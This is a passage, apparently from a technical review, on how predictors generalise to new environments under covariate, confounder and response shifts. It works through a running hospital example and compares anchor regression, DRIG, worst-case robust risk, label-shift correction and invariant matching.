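Even when support overlap holds, a change in how often covariate values occur can mislead the training method. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) call this shift *invariant covariate shift* in *Weighted Risk Invariance*. For example, one hospital may have more smokers than another even though smoking has the same relationship with lung cancer in both.

Some methods look for an invariant predictor by requiring equal error in every training environment. This goes wrong when outcomes are harder to predict for some patients than for others. Suppose the correct predictor has a squared error of 1 for mild cases and 3 for severe ones. Its average error is 1.4 in a hospital where 80 per cent of cases are mild and 2.6 in one where 20 per cent are mild. A method that penalises this gap therefore penalises the correct predictor.

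Weighted risk invariance multiplies each patient's error by the frequency of that patient's invariant features in the *other* hospital. The first hospital's weighted error is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.64, and the second's is also 0.64. Any predictor that uses only the invariant features has equal weighted errors between environments. A linear regression model with equal weighted errors uses only the invariant features if there are more training environments than non-invariant features and the reweighted environments are sufficiently varied.

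A patient whose invariant features never occur in the other hospital gets a weight of zero, so the comparison provides no information about that patient and only the ordinary training error affects the model's prediction. An older approach weights by the ratio of the two frequencies, which requires every feature value seen in one hospital to occur in the other. Multiplying by the frequency avoids this requirement.

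The modeller does not know the invariant features beforehand, so the method alternates between learning the predictor and estimating the frequencies, and it is not guaranteed to converge. Wong, Gleason and colleagues tested it on images of coloured digits, where colour was misleading, some digits had noisier labels and the mix of digits differed between environments. It reached 75 per cent accuracy, against 61 for IRM and 51 for the pooled predictor. They selected models using validation data from the test environment, which a modeller facing a new environment would not have.

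### Noise that reaches beyond the support

Some newer methods extrapolate by making an assumption about where the noise enters. Shen and Meinshausen contrast Y = g(X) + η, where the noise is added to the outcome, with Y = g(X + η), where it is added to the covariate. In the first model, the training outcomes depend on g only at points in the training support of X. In the second, a patient with a recorded severity of 1 and a noise term of 2 has the outcome g(3), so the data carry information about g at 3 even if no recorded severity is that high.

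In the hospital example, suppose that the noise ranges from −2 to 2. If g is the identity, some patients with a recorded severity of 1 have outcomes near 3. If g almost levels off above 1, hardly any have outcomes much above 1. The mean alone can't separate this from other explanations, so Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, fits the whole distribution of Y given X. They prove that it can extrapolate when g is strictly increasing or decreasing, and that more noise helps. The modeller can't tell which of the two noise models is right from the fact that {X1} is invariant. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses the same noise structure to predict the joint effect of several covariates from data where they vary along one axis at a time.

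Another approach is to assume that the function is very smooth. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for holomorphic functions well outside the training support. Holomorphic functions are analytic, so this assumption rules out the function with a ceiling. The estimators also need an estimate of the new environment's support, which a modeller may not have.

A third approach uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews methods that first rescale the covariate and the response to a standard distribution. After rescaling, the median response is often close to linear for very large covariates, so the modeller can extend it some way beyond the data, depending on the sample size. These methods assume that the extreme values come from the training distribution.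 They therefore suit a hospital that will eventually admit a sicker patient than any so far, but they are not guaranteed to work at a different hospital.

Weather forecasting tests prediction beyond past records on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues found that three AI weather models, each producing a single forecast, underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and by more when the records fell by larger margins. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that even a perfect forecast of the average would look too low if the evaluation kept only events that turned out to be extreme. They compared four AI systems that forecast a whole distribution with the leading physics-based ensemble, using records set on land in 2022 and counting false alarms as well as misses. The AI systems did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time and record margin.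 For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

However, a local record is not necessarily a new value for the AI models, which are trained on data from the whole globe. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be common in another. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds an AI advantage on record heat, but says its results do not rule out limits on extrapolation beyond the training distribution.

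## What happens when the new environment shifts covariates that training left alone?

In the running model, a new hospital can have sicker patients than any training hospital (m = 5 instead of 0 or 2) or doctors who prescribe more freely (d = 2 instead of 0). The training hospitals differed in m, but all had d = 0. A larger m does not harm the predictors X1 and (X1 + X2)/2, while a shift in d harms one of them in world A and the other in world B. Several methods offer guarantees against stronger versions of shifts seen in training, but much less can be guaranteed for shifts in a new direction.

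### Stronger shifts in a familiar direction

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use differences between training environments to prepare for larger differences of the same kind. An *anchor* is a variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the environment label. For a linear predictor b, let μ_e(b) be the mean of its residuals in environment e, σ_e²(b) their variance, and w_e the share of the data from e. Anchor regression minimises

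Σ_e w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ_e w_e μ_e(b)².

With γ = 1 this is an ordinary pooled regression. A larger γ penalises models whose predictions are too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

If the model is linear and each environment adds constants to some of the equations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalized objective equals the largest expected error over all shifts whose square is at most γ times the average squared shift in training. This is because the mean residual is proportional to the shift, so multiplying a shift by √γ multiplies the squared mean residual by γ and leaves the variance unchanged. For shifts in several variables, the bound applies in every direction at once, so it allows no shift in a direction that had none in training, however large γ is.

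Their worked example has the form of the frailty example, in which no set of covariates is invariant, but with twice the effect of frailty on harm:

- X1 := m + H + N1
- Y := X1 + 2H + NY

Here H is unrecorded frailty with variance 1. The training hospitals have m = 0 and m = 2, so their average is 1. The table gives the expected squared error in a new hospital whose m differs from that average by s.

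| Predictor | Slope on X1 | s = 1, as in training | s = 2.24 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5 ≈ 2.24, and no linear predictor has a worst-case error below 4.43 over that range. Once s exceeds about 3.5, the causal slope does better, so the modeller has to judge how much larger future shifts could be. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor with the lowest worst-case error for one class of interventions can do worse than the causal function when the real interventions fall outside that class.

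The environment label can be very coarse. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), for instance, each environment is a whole intensive-care data set. If the anchor is a number, such as hospital size, the guarantee also requires the anchor's effect on the covariates to be linear. Suppose instead that this effect could be any continuous function and the new hospital is larger than any in training. Christiansen and colleagues show that if there is hidden confounding, every linear predictor except the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large error, because nobody knows how far the covariates will move.

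Another limitation is that γ scales all the training shifts together. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example where 90 per cent of environments shift one covariate by 1 in either direction and the other 10 per cent shift a second covariate by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both covariates. The rare shift has a square of 9, so covering it requires γ = 10, which also prepares the predictor for shifts of 3 in the first covariate and reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien's version replaces the average squared mean residual with the average over the worst 10 per cent of environments, and it covers the rare shift with γ = 1. It still gives no protection against shifts in directions that no training environment shifted.

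### Using changes in spread

Two hospitals can have the same average prescribing habits and still differ in how much their doctors vary. Anchor regression uses only differences in means, so it ignores this. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients) that uses both. It requires a reference environment whose noise is no larger than that of any other environment in any direction, where noise includes the environment's shifts. The objective is

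R_0(b) + γ Σ_e w_e (R_e(b) − R_0(b)),

where R_e is the expected squared error in environment e and R_0 is the error in the reference environment. Again γ = 1 gives the pooled regression. If the environments differ only by mean shifts and the reference has none, the objective is the same as that of anchor regression.

For linear models, Shen and colleagues prove that the DRIG predictor has the lowest worst-case error over all new environments whose noise satisfies

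E[v vᵀ] ≤ S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e (S_e − S_0).

Here v is the vector of noise terms in the new environment, and S_e is the matrix of average squares and products of the noise terms in environment e. The inequality means that in every direction the average squared noise is no larger than the right-hand side allows. The guarantee holds even if the modeller doesn't know the causal graph and can't identify the causal coefficients.

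In World A, DRIG can achieve a lower error than pooled or anchor regression. Suppose the second training hospital has m = 2 as before, but d now varies from doctor to doctor with mean 0 and variance 1. For predictors of the form (1−b)·X1 + b·X2, pooled regression and anchor regression with any γ both choose b = 0.4, because the mean residuals are zero in both hospitals. In a new hospital with d = 2, their error is 0.6² + 0.4² + 4·0.4² = 1.16. DRIG with γ = 8 and equal weights allows d² to average up to 4, so it minimises (1−b)² + b² + 4b². This gives b = 1/6 and a worst-case error of 0.83, which is also lower than the error of 1 from predicting with X1 alone.

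With only two environments, a method that relies on mean shifts can protect against shifts in at most two directions. Shen and colleagues show that DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment changes the spread of all the variables. But if d is exactly 0 for every doctor in both hospitals, the entries for d in S_e − S_0 are zero and neither method helps.

In the original running model, the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has zero mean residual in both hospitals and the lowest error in each. Anchor regression therefore selects it for every γ, and in world A its error is 25.5 when d = 10. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes this problem in general. With two environments, the anchor penalty imposes only one condition, equal mean residuals, which many predictors can satisfy. In this model, every choice of b satisfies it.

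In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) create artificial environments from a single data set by giving more weight to patients with certain predicted values. They look for a predictor with the same error in all of them. In the running model, X1 and (X1 + X2)/2 both meet this condition because their errors don't depend on the predicted value, and (X1 + X2)/2 is more accurate. Reweighting cannot reproduce a change in d in world A because it doesn't change the distribution of Y given all the covariates. Yang and colleagues can identify the causal function under an extra condition, and they suggest combining their penalty with DRIG because the two protect against different kinds of shift.

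### The additive-shift model

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do when some of the shifts are new. In their model, environment e produces data according to

- X_e = A_e + η
- Y_e = β*ᵀX_e + ξ

The vector A_e is the environment's shift, which may be random but is independent of the noise terms η and ξ. The causal coefficients β* and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. The noise terms can be correlated, either because of a hidden confounder or because some covariates are effects of Y. The model does not allow direct interventions on Y or on the confounder.

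The modeller supplies a matrix M that bounds the shift in the new environment: E[A Aᵀ] ≤ M, with the same meaning of ≤ as before. The residual of a predictor β is (β* − β)ᵀ(A + η) + ξ. Squaring it, averaging and replacing E[A Aᵀ] by its largest allowed value M gives the *robust risk*, the largest expected error within the bound:

(β* − β)ᵀ(Σ_η + M)(β* − β) + 2(β* − β)ᵀΣ_ηξ + σ_ξ².

Σ_η is the covariance matrix of η, Σ_ηξ is the vector of covariances between η and ξ, and σ_ξ² is the variance of ξ. The predictor that minimises the robust risk is

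β* + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Σ_ηξ.

When M = 0, the predictor is the ordinary regression in an unshifted environment. As M grows in every direction, the correction term shrinks and the predictor's coefficients approach the causal coefficients.

Suppose X2 may shift by an amount d with d² at most 4. In world A, β* = (1, 0), η = (N1, N1 + NY + N2) and ξ = NY, so Σ_η has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), and Σ_ηξ = (0, 1). Adding 4 to the diagonal entry of Σ_η for X2 and applying the formula gives a correction of (−1/6, 1/6). The robust predictor is 5/6·X1 + 1/6·X2, the same as the DRIG predictor above. In world B there is no confounding, so Σ_ηξ = 0 and the robust predictor is (X1 + X2)/2. Computing the robust predictor therefore requires knowing which world is true.

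Kostin and colleagues call two sets of parameters *observationally equivalent* if they give every training environment the same means, variances and covariances. They prove that training data determine β* only along the directions in which the training environments shifted the covariates. In the running model, raising m by 1 raises X1, X2 and Y by 1 each, so the two causal coefficients must add up to 1, but the data don't determine how that total is divided between X1 and X2. If the coefficient of X2 is t and the coefficient of X1 is 1 − t, then world A has t = 0 and world B has t = 1/2. Every other value of t also fits the training data, with a different amount of hidden confounding to compensate.

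If the test shifts stay within the training directions, all models that fit the training data imply the same robust risk, and anchor regression can minimise it. Otherwise the robust risk varies across these models, and Kostin and colleagues define a predictor's *worst-case robust risk* as its largest error over all allowed shifts and all these models.

### A compromise between the two worlds

The two worlds are simple enough to work out the best compromise by hand. Take the predictor (1−b)·X1 + b·X2. Its weights add up to one, so m has no effect on its error, and its residual is

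Y − (1−b)·X1 − b·X2 = (t − b)(X2 − X1) + ξ.

With d = 0, the expected square of the residual is the training error, (1−b)² + b² = 1 − 2b + 2b², in both worlds. A shift d adds d to X2 − X1 and therefore (t − b)·d to the residual. Since the shift is independent of the noise, the error in the new hospital is

1 − 2b + 2b² + (t − b)²·d².

With d² = 4, the added term is 4b² in world A and 4(1/2 − b)² in world B.

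| b | Training error | World A, d² = 4 | World B, d² = 4 | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two errors are equal when b = 1/2 − b, so b = 1/4. Below 1/4, the error in world B is larger and falls as b increases. Above 1/4, the error in world A is larger and rises with b, since 1 − 2b + 6b² has its minimum at b = 1/6. The larger error is therefore smallest at b = 1/4, which gives the predictor 3/4·X1 + 1/4·X2. This predictor is not the best in either world, and its set of covariates, {X1, X2}, is not invariant in world A's new hospital.

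Adding a constant to the prediction would not help, because d could be either 2 or −2. The lower figure of 0.75 found earlier applies to a modeller who knows that d is 2. The compromise depends on how large a shift the modeller expects. For d² up to 2, the best b is 1/(2 + d²), which falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as d² grows. For larger shifts, the best b stays at 1/4 and the worst-case error is 0.625 + d²/16. This error still grows without limit, but at a quarter of the rate for b = 0 or b = 1/2.

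The answer is the same if t can be anything between 0 and 1/2, because (t − b)² is largest at one of the two ends, but it changes if t can fall outside that range. Without any limit on t, the worst-case robust risk is infinite, so Kostin and colleagues assume a bound C on the length of the vector β*. With C = 1, t can be anything from 0 to 1. By symmetry, the best choice is then b = 1/2, which is the pooled regression, and the worst-case error is 1.5. If a modeller can rule out t above 1/2, perhaps because doctors are confident that the drug does less harm than the infection, the worst-case error can be reduced to 0.875.

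### Why existing methods lose their advantage

Kostin and colleagues derive a formula for the worst-case robust risk when the bound on the shifts has the form γ·M_seen + γ'·R Rᵀ. M_seen covers directions that shifted in training, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors in new directions. The risk is the sum of three terms:

- the error in an unshifted environment;
- γ·(β_S − β)ᵀM_seen(β_S − β), where β_S is the part of β* that the training data determine;
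- γ'·(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)², where C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²) is the largest possible size of the undetermined part.

The last term is there because the undetermined part of β* could point exactly opposite to the predictor's weights in the new directions. For large enough γ', the best predictor gives those directions no weight.

For example, suppose hospitals also measure a hormone, X6, that is standard normal in both training hospitals. Harm in the training data equals X1 + X6 plus standard normal noise. The hormone may cause the harm, or a hidden condition may raise both. Let its causal coefficient be anything from −1 to 1, and let the new hospital shift the hormone by an amount with square D. A predictor X1 + w·X6, with w between 0 and 1, has a worst-case error of

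1 + (1 − w)² + D·(1 + w)².

Pooled regression gives w = 1, and so does anchor regression for every γ, because only X1 shifted in training. If D is below 1, the best w is (1 − D)/(1 + D), and for larger shifts it is 0.

| D | Pooled and anchor regression (w = 1) | Leaving the hormone out (w = 0) | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 (w = 1) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.8 (w = 0.6) |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (w = 0) |
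| 4 | 17 | 6 | 6 (w = 0) |

Kostin and colleagues prove the general version. Anchor regression is optimal as the new shifts shrink to zero, but for larger ones its worst-case error grows faster than necessary, unless it already gives the new directions no weight, as in the running model with C = 1. When all the test shifts are in new directions, its error grows at the same rate as pooled regression's. In their simulations with shifts only in familiar directions, anchor regression's error levelled off while pooled regression's kept rising. When they added shifts in new directions, both errors rose steeply, while the worst-case robust predictor's rose much more slowly. The ranking was similar on gene-expression data.

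The formulas hold for linear models, and the bound C cannot be determined from the data. If C is too small, the true coefficients may lie outside the candidate set, in which case the guarantee fails. If C is too large, the predictor may drop useful covariates.

### Bounds from a causal diagram

Jalaldoust and colleagues apply the same worst-case reasoning to classification, and use a selection diagram instead of a bound on the size of the shift. Mechanisms marked in the diagram may change in any way. When all variables take finitely many values, a finite list of possible responses to the parents can represent every mechanism. The method searches for the models that reproduce the training distributions, agree on all unmarked mechanisms, and maximize a given classifier's error in the new environment. This maximum is a tight upper bound on the error.

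In one of their examples, Y depends on whether an even or odd number of ten binary causes are present, but a hidden variable flips the result in 20 per cent of cases. In training, a covariate W records with few mistakes whether a flip occurred. Another covariate, Z, copies Y 90 per cent of the time and W otherwise. The diagram allows the causes and the mechanism of W to change, but not the mechanisms of Y and Z. A classifier that uses the causes and W is wrong in 1 and 4 per cent of cases in the two training environments, but in 90 per cent in the worst environment that fits the assumptions. A classifier that uses only the ten causes is wrong in 20 per cent of cases in every environment. Using Z, an effect of Y, as the prediction of Y is wrong in about 5 per cent at worst.

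To find the best classifier, the algorithm repeatedly constructs the worst environment for the current classifier, then retrains the classifier to do well on all the environments constructed so far. With enough data, the result has the lowest worst-case error that the diagram and the training data allow. In the example, the algorithm arrived at the classifier based on Z. The bound on its error depends on the diagram being correct, so the error could exceed the bound in a new hospital where the mechanism of Z is different.

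### A new link to a hidden confounder

The shifts discussed so far either left the influence of hidden variables on the covariates unchanged or came with a diagram that helped limit the shift's effects. Christiansen and colleagues show in Proposition 4.2 that if an intervention can change this influence, generalisation may be impossible even when the training data identify the causal function.

The frailty example can illustrate their proof. With F for frailty, which has variance 1, its equations are X1 := m + F + N1 and Y := X1 + F + NY. The two training hospitals differ in m, and comparing them reveals the causal slope of 1. Now write the hidden variable on another scale, H = σF, and replace F by H/σ in both equations. The training data are the same for every positive σ, so nobody can learn σ from them. In a new hospital, frailty alone determines how severe an infection becomes, with X1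 := H. Substituting F = X1/σ gives

Y = (1 + 1/σ)·X1 + NY.

A slope c has an error of (1 + (1 − c)σ)² + 1. The best slope is therefore 2 if σ = 1 and 1.1 if σ = 10, with an error of 1 in both cases. The pooled regression on X1 in the training hospitals has a slope of 4/3, which gives an error of 1.44 for σ = 1, 6.44 for σ = 10 and more than 1,000 for σ = 100. The causal slope is the only one whose error stays bounded, but that error is 2 for every σ, above the lowest possible error of 1. No single predictor comes close to the best one for every σ, so the training distribution does not admit generalisation to this class of interventions.

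Generalisation becomes possible if the class also contains a hospital where severity is unrelated to frailty. No predictor can have an error below 2 there, so 2 is the lowest achievable worst-case error, and the causal slope has an error of 2 in every hospital. Adding this hospital lowers the standard for generalisation but does not improve predictions in the original new hospital.

A binary response limits how bad things can get. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, study a hidden variable U that affects both X and Y, where the mechanism of Y is the same everywhere but the relationship between U and X can change. In any environment,

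P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) × P(y | x, u).

Only the first factor changes between environments. In the paper's example, people on a panel answer moral questions. Different panels attract different people to a question, but a person with given values answers it the same way in every panel. Training data determine the sum but not the two factors.

Even so, the sum can restrict the prediction in a new environment. Suppose the modeller knows that, among training patients with a certain severity, half were frail and 40 per cent came to harm. The risk among the frail patients is then at most 80 per cent, since a higher risk would push the total above 40 per cent even if no other patients came to harm. The same limit applies to the patients who were not frail. The risk at that severity in a new hospital is therefore at most 80 per cent, whatever its share of frail patients. If the modeller doesn't know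 the share of frail patients in training, they can't derive even this bound.

To get useful bounds without recording U, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that both factors have a simple linear form in the features of a large pretrained model. As before, they then alternate between constructing the worst environment and retraining the predictor. They prove that, if the optimisation in each round succeeds, the final predictor has the lowest worst-case error over the environments their assumptions allow.

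## What happens when the new environment changes the response itself?

Every condition so far has forbidden the environment to act on the mechanism of Y, as in the assumption of Magliacane and colleagues that it has no direct effect on Y. Hospitals can break this rule in ordinary ways. One may have worse nursing, for example, so that equally sick patients come to more harm. In the running model, suppose the new hospital has

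Y := X1 + c + NY,

while c was 0 in both training hospitals. Doctors still prescribe in response to the harm, so X2 := Y + d + N2 as before.

The prediction X1 is now too low by c on average, and its squared error is 1 + c². The prediction (X1 + X2)/2 is too low by only c/2 when d = 0, because the doctors see the extra harm and prescribe more. Its squared error is (2 + c²)/4. The table also includes the pooled regression on X2 alone, 1/4 + 3·X2/4, for a hospital with m = 1, the training average.

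| New hospital | X1 | (X1 + X2)/2 | X2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, d = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| c = 1, d = 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| c = 2, d = 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| c = 0, d = 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.94 |
| c = 2, d = 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.69 |

When the prescribing changes (d = 2), the parent of Y gives the best prediction and X2 alone the worst. When the harm changes (c = 2), X2 alone gives the best prediction and the parent of Y the worst, even though X2 alone was not invariant in training. Nothing in the training data indicates which change to expect.

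X2 helps predict Y only because it is an effect of Y. In world B, where the drug is a cause of the harm, adding c to the equation for Y raises the error of (X1 + X2)/2 to 0.5 + c², or 4.5 when c = 2.

Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example with two covariates that are both effects of Y. The mean of Y moves from 1 in training to −1 in the new environment, and each covariate also has a shift of its own. Y has no parents, so the causal predictor is the constant 0. Its error in the new environment is 1.2, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary regression fitted in the training environment and 0.04 for the best linear predictor. A method that makes the mean prediction the same in both environments does worst, with an error of 4.07. It relies on the one covariate whose distribution did not change, which happened only because that covariate's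 own shift cancelled the effect of the shift in Y.

### Where such changes come from

If the environment has a direct arrow into Y, no set of covariates can block it, and a set can be invariant only by coincidence. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) therefore requires a stable mechanism for Y as well as d-separation from the mechanisms that can change. Whether any of what was learned in training still applies depends on why the mechanism for Y changed.

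Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a model that learned from hospitalised pneumonia patients that those with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but the model's data didn't record this. Its developers wanted to use it to decide whom to admit, and its prediction was dangerously wrong for patients not yet admitted. The risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have stayed the same under a different admission policy. Recording a missing cause can therefore create an invariant set, although here nobody knows who will get intensive care when the admission decision is made. The cause must also have varied in training, because its effect can't be estimated from data in which it is always 0.

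**A shifted hidden confounder.** In the frailty example, X1 := F + N1 and Y := X1 + F + NY. Let frailty F have mean 0 in training and mean f in the new hospital. The equation for Y stays the same, but the distribution of Y given X1 changes. The best training prediction from X1 is 1.5·X1, and its mean squared error in the new hospital is 1.5 + f²/4. If staff also record a rough frailty score, equal to F plus standard normal noise, the best training prediction from X1 and the score has an error of 1.33 + f²/9. At f = 3 the errors are 3.75 without the score and 2.33 with it. If staff recorded F exactly, {X1, F} would be invariant and the error would be 1 for any f.

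Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, found the same pattern in a simulation. A regression on the observed covariate alone got the direction of the relationship wrong, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment's covariates corrected the direction, and adding a covariate related to the confounder improved the predictions further. They prove that predicting well under such shifts requires learning both invariant relationships and ones specific to each environment. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of such changes in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders.

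**A new labelling rule.** *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls changes in how people define or assign the classes *annotation shift*. Suppose the new hospital records Y + c where the others record Y. Doctors react to the actual harm, not the recorded value, so X2 does not change, and the error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 0.5 + c², as in world B. Both {X1} and {X1, X2} remain invariant for harm as the old hospitals defined it, so a modeller who knows both labelling rules may be able to translate between them. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) advises asking whether the hospitals that will use a model apply the same diagnostic criteria as those behind its training data.

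**Selection that depends on Y.** A referral hospital receives patients partly because they have already come to harm. Suppose a patient's chance of being there is proportional to e^(kY). At any values of the covariates, this raises the mean of Y by k times its variance, which is k given X1 and k/2 given both covariates. The errors are therefore 1 + k² with X1 and (2 + k²)/4 with both covariates, the same as for a shift c = k. No set is invariant, but the distribution of the covariates *given Y* does not change, because selection depends only on Y.

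### Reweighting when the covariates given the response are stable

*Label shift* assumes that the distribution of the covariates given Y, rather than that of Y given X_S, is the same in every environment, and that only the frequency of each value of Y changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to use this assumption with any classifier and unlabelled patients from the new hospital.

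Suppose half the training patients were ill, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones. If it flags 35 per cent of patients in the new hospital, the share q of ill patients there solves 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.35, so q is 25 per cent. The modeller then gives each ill training patient a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and each healthy one 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and retrains. This method requires label shift, training examples of every class that occurs in the new hospital, and a classifier whose average outputs for the classes are linearly independent. With two classes, the last condition means that the classifier must flag ill and healthy patients at different rates.

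The assumption suits diseases that cause symptoms. It fails for a shift c in the running model, because X1 causes Y, and a patient with a given amount of harm has a milder infection on average where c is larger. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also lets the distribution of the covariates given Y change, within a class of functions that the modeller chooses. Some such limit is necessary because, as *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) points out, unlabelled data from the new environment do not in general determine that distribution.

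Chen and Bühlmann assume instead that some combination of the covariates keeps its distribution given Y. Their method, *conditional invariant residual matching*, has three steps:

1. Compare at least two training environments to find a combination of covariates whose mean given Y is the same in all of them. This combination serves as a stand-in for Y.
2. Subtract from each covariate the part that moves with the stand-in.
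3. Fit a regression, allowing only predictors for which the remaining part has the same mean in the training and new environments.

In their example, the matching method went wrong because a shift in Y looked like a shift in the covariates. The second step prevents this. The guarantees cover the case where every covariate is an effect of Y. When some covariates are causes and others are effects, as in the running model, the problem remains open unless the modeller already knows which are the causes.

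### The invariant matching property

Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, handle such mixtures in linear models by using one covariate to detect the change in Y. In the running model with d = 0, the mean of X2 given X1 in the new hospital is X1 + c. Nobody needs labels to estimate it, since it involves only covariates. The best prediction of Y is (X1 + c + X2)/2, so

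best prediction = ½ · (mean of X2 given X1 in this hospital) + ½ · X2.

The weights of ½ are the same for every c, and the error stays at 0.5. The relation also holds when the effect of severity on harm changes, say from Y := X1 + NY to Y := 3·X1 + NY, because the regression of X2 on X1 changes to match. Du and Xiang call this the *invariant matching property*. In general, the best linear prediction of Y from a set S must equal λ times the best linear prediction of one covariate X_k from a set R, plus a linear function of the covariates, where λ and the function's coefficients are the same in every environment.

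They prove that two training environments are enough to learn the coefficients, provided the prediction of X_k differs between them. The two original hospitals don't meet this condition because both have c = 0, which makes the mean of X2 given X1 equal to X1 in each. Their data therefore cannot show whether to use X1 itself or the hospital's own regression of X2 on X1. One training hospital with a different c would be enough to distinguish the two.

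Y must also have at least one child whose mechanism stays the same in the new environment. If Y has no children, the covariates in the new hospital contain no information about how Y has changed. If the child's own mechanism changes, the method wrongly attributes that change to Y. In a hospital with c = 0 and d = 2, it would treat the extra prescriptions as evidence of extra harm and predict 2 too high, with an error of 4.5, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected average and 1 for X1. A modeller with only covariates can estimate c + d, but not c and d separately. The formula above also fails if the amount of noise in Y changes, because the best weight on X2 depends on it. A weaker version still recovers the best prediction from the parents, X1 + c.

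In simulations with nine variables, five training environments and five test environments, Du and Xiang changed the equation for Y up to five times as much in testing as in training. The matching method improved on ordinary regression, but none of the methods that assume a stable mechanism for Y did. When they gradually let the child variable that was supposed to stay unchanged change too, the median error stayed low under mild changes, but the errors quickly became more variable. The search also takes a lot of computation because it tries every combination of X_k, R and S, about 33,000 for 8 covariates and 143 million for 15.

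They also predicted COVID-19 cases in eight US cities and counties, mostly in the east, from data on five western cities. Pfister and colleagues' method found no stable set at the 5 per cent level, as one would expect if the mechanism of Y differed between cities. The matching method had a lower error than ordinary regression in five of the eight places. Its average error was 0.12, against 0.17 for regression, in the four places with fewer cases, and 0.51 against 0.55 in the other four. A method based on invariance given Y did slightly better than matching in the first group (0.11) and worse in the second (0.62).

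Changes in Y can even help find its causes. According to *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023), the parents of Y generally fail the invariance test when the environments intervene only on Y. But if the effect of every parent varies, the matching property holds, under mild assumptions, only for sets S and R that contain all the parents, so an analyst can search for the parents by looking for sets with this property.

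### Modelling the differences between environments

The methods above need unlabelled patients from the new hospital. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) do not need these patients, and they accept that no invariant representation exists. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, two identical patients can have different labels, and no function of the X-ray removes the dependence on the hospital. Slavutsky and Blei aim for the best average performance over hospitals from the same population as the training hospitals, and do not protect against poor performance at the worst one.

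Their main model adds a random intercept for each environment to a neural network:

1. Every hospital shares a representation f(x) and weights β. Hospital e also has its own intercept γ_e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².
2. The mean of Y is a fixed increasing function of β·f(x) + γ_e. Training chooses f, β and σ to make the outcomes in each hospital jointly as probable as possible, averaging over the unknown γ_e.
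3. For a new hospital, the model averages its predictions over the fitted distribution of γ.

For a yes-or-no outcome with a logistic function, suppose the shared part puts a patient's risk at 88 per cent. If σ = 2, the average risk over hospitals is about 77 per cent. The predicted class is the same, but the predicted probability is closer to 50 per cent because the new hospital may differ.

Slavutsky and Blei split the average error into three parts: the variation between hospitals that no predictor can remove without knowing the hospital, the information lost in the representation, and the misfit of the predictor that uses it. Forcing the representation to be independent of the hospital can increase the information loss. They prove that nothing is lost when some invariant representation keeps everything in x that is relevant to Y, because the most compact robust representation is then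 also invariant.

In a simulation where the environment adds to Y, the random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible error for every size of that effect, while IRM and the pooled predictor fell behind as the effect grew. When the environment also changed the effect of a covariate, the random-intercept model was no longer exact but still beat the others. It also came closest to the optimum on coloured digits, including when colour affected the label in opposite directions in training and testing. It had the highest accuracy on tumour images from unseen hospitals.

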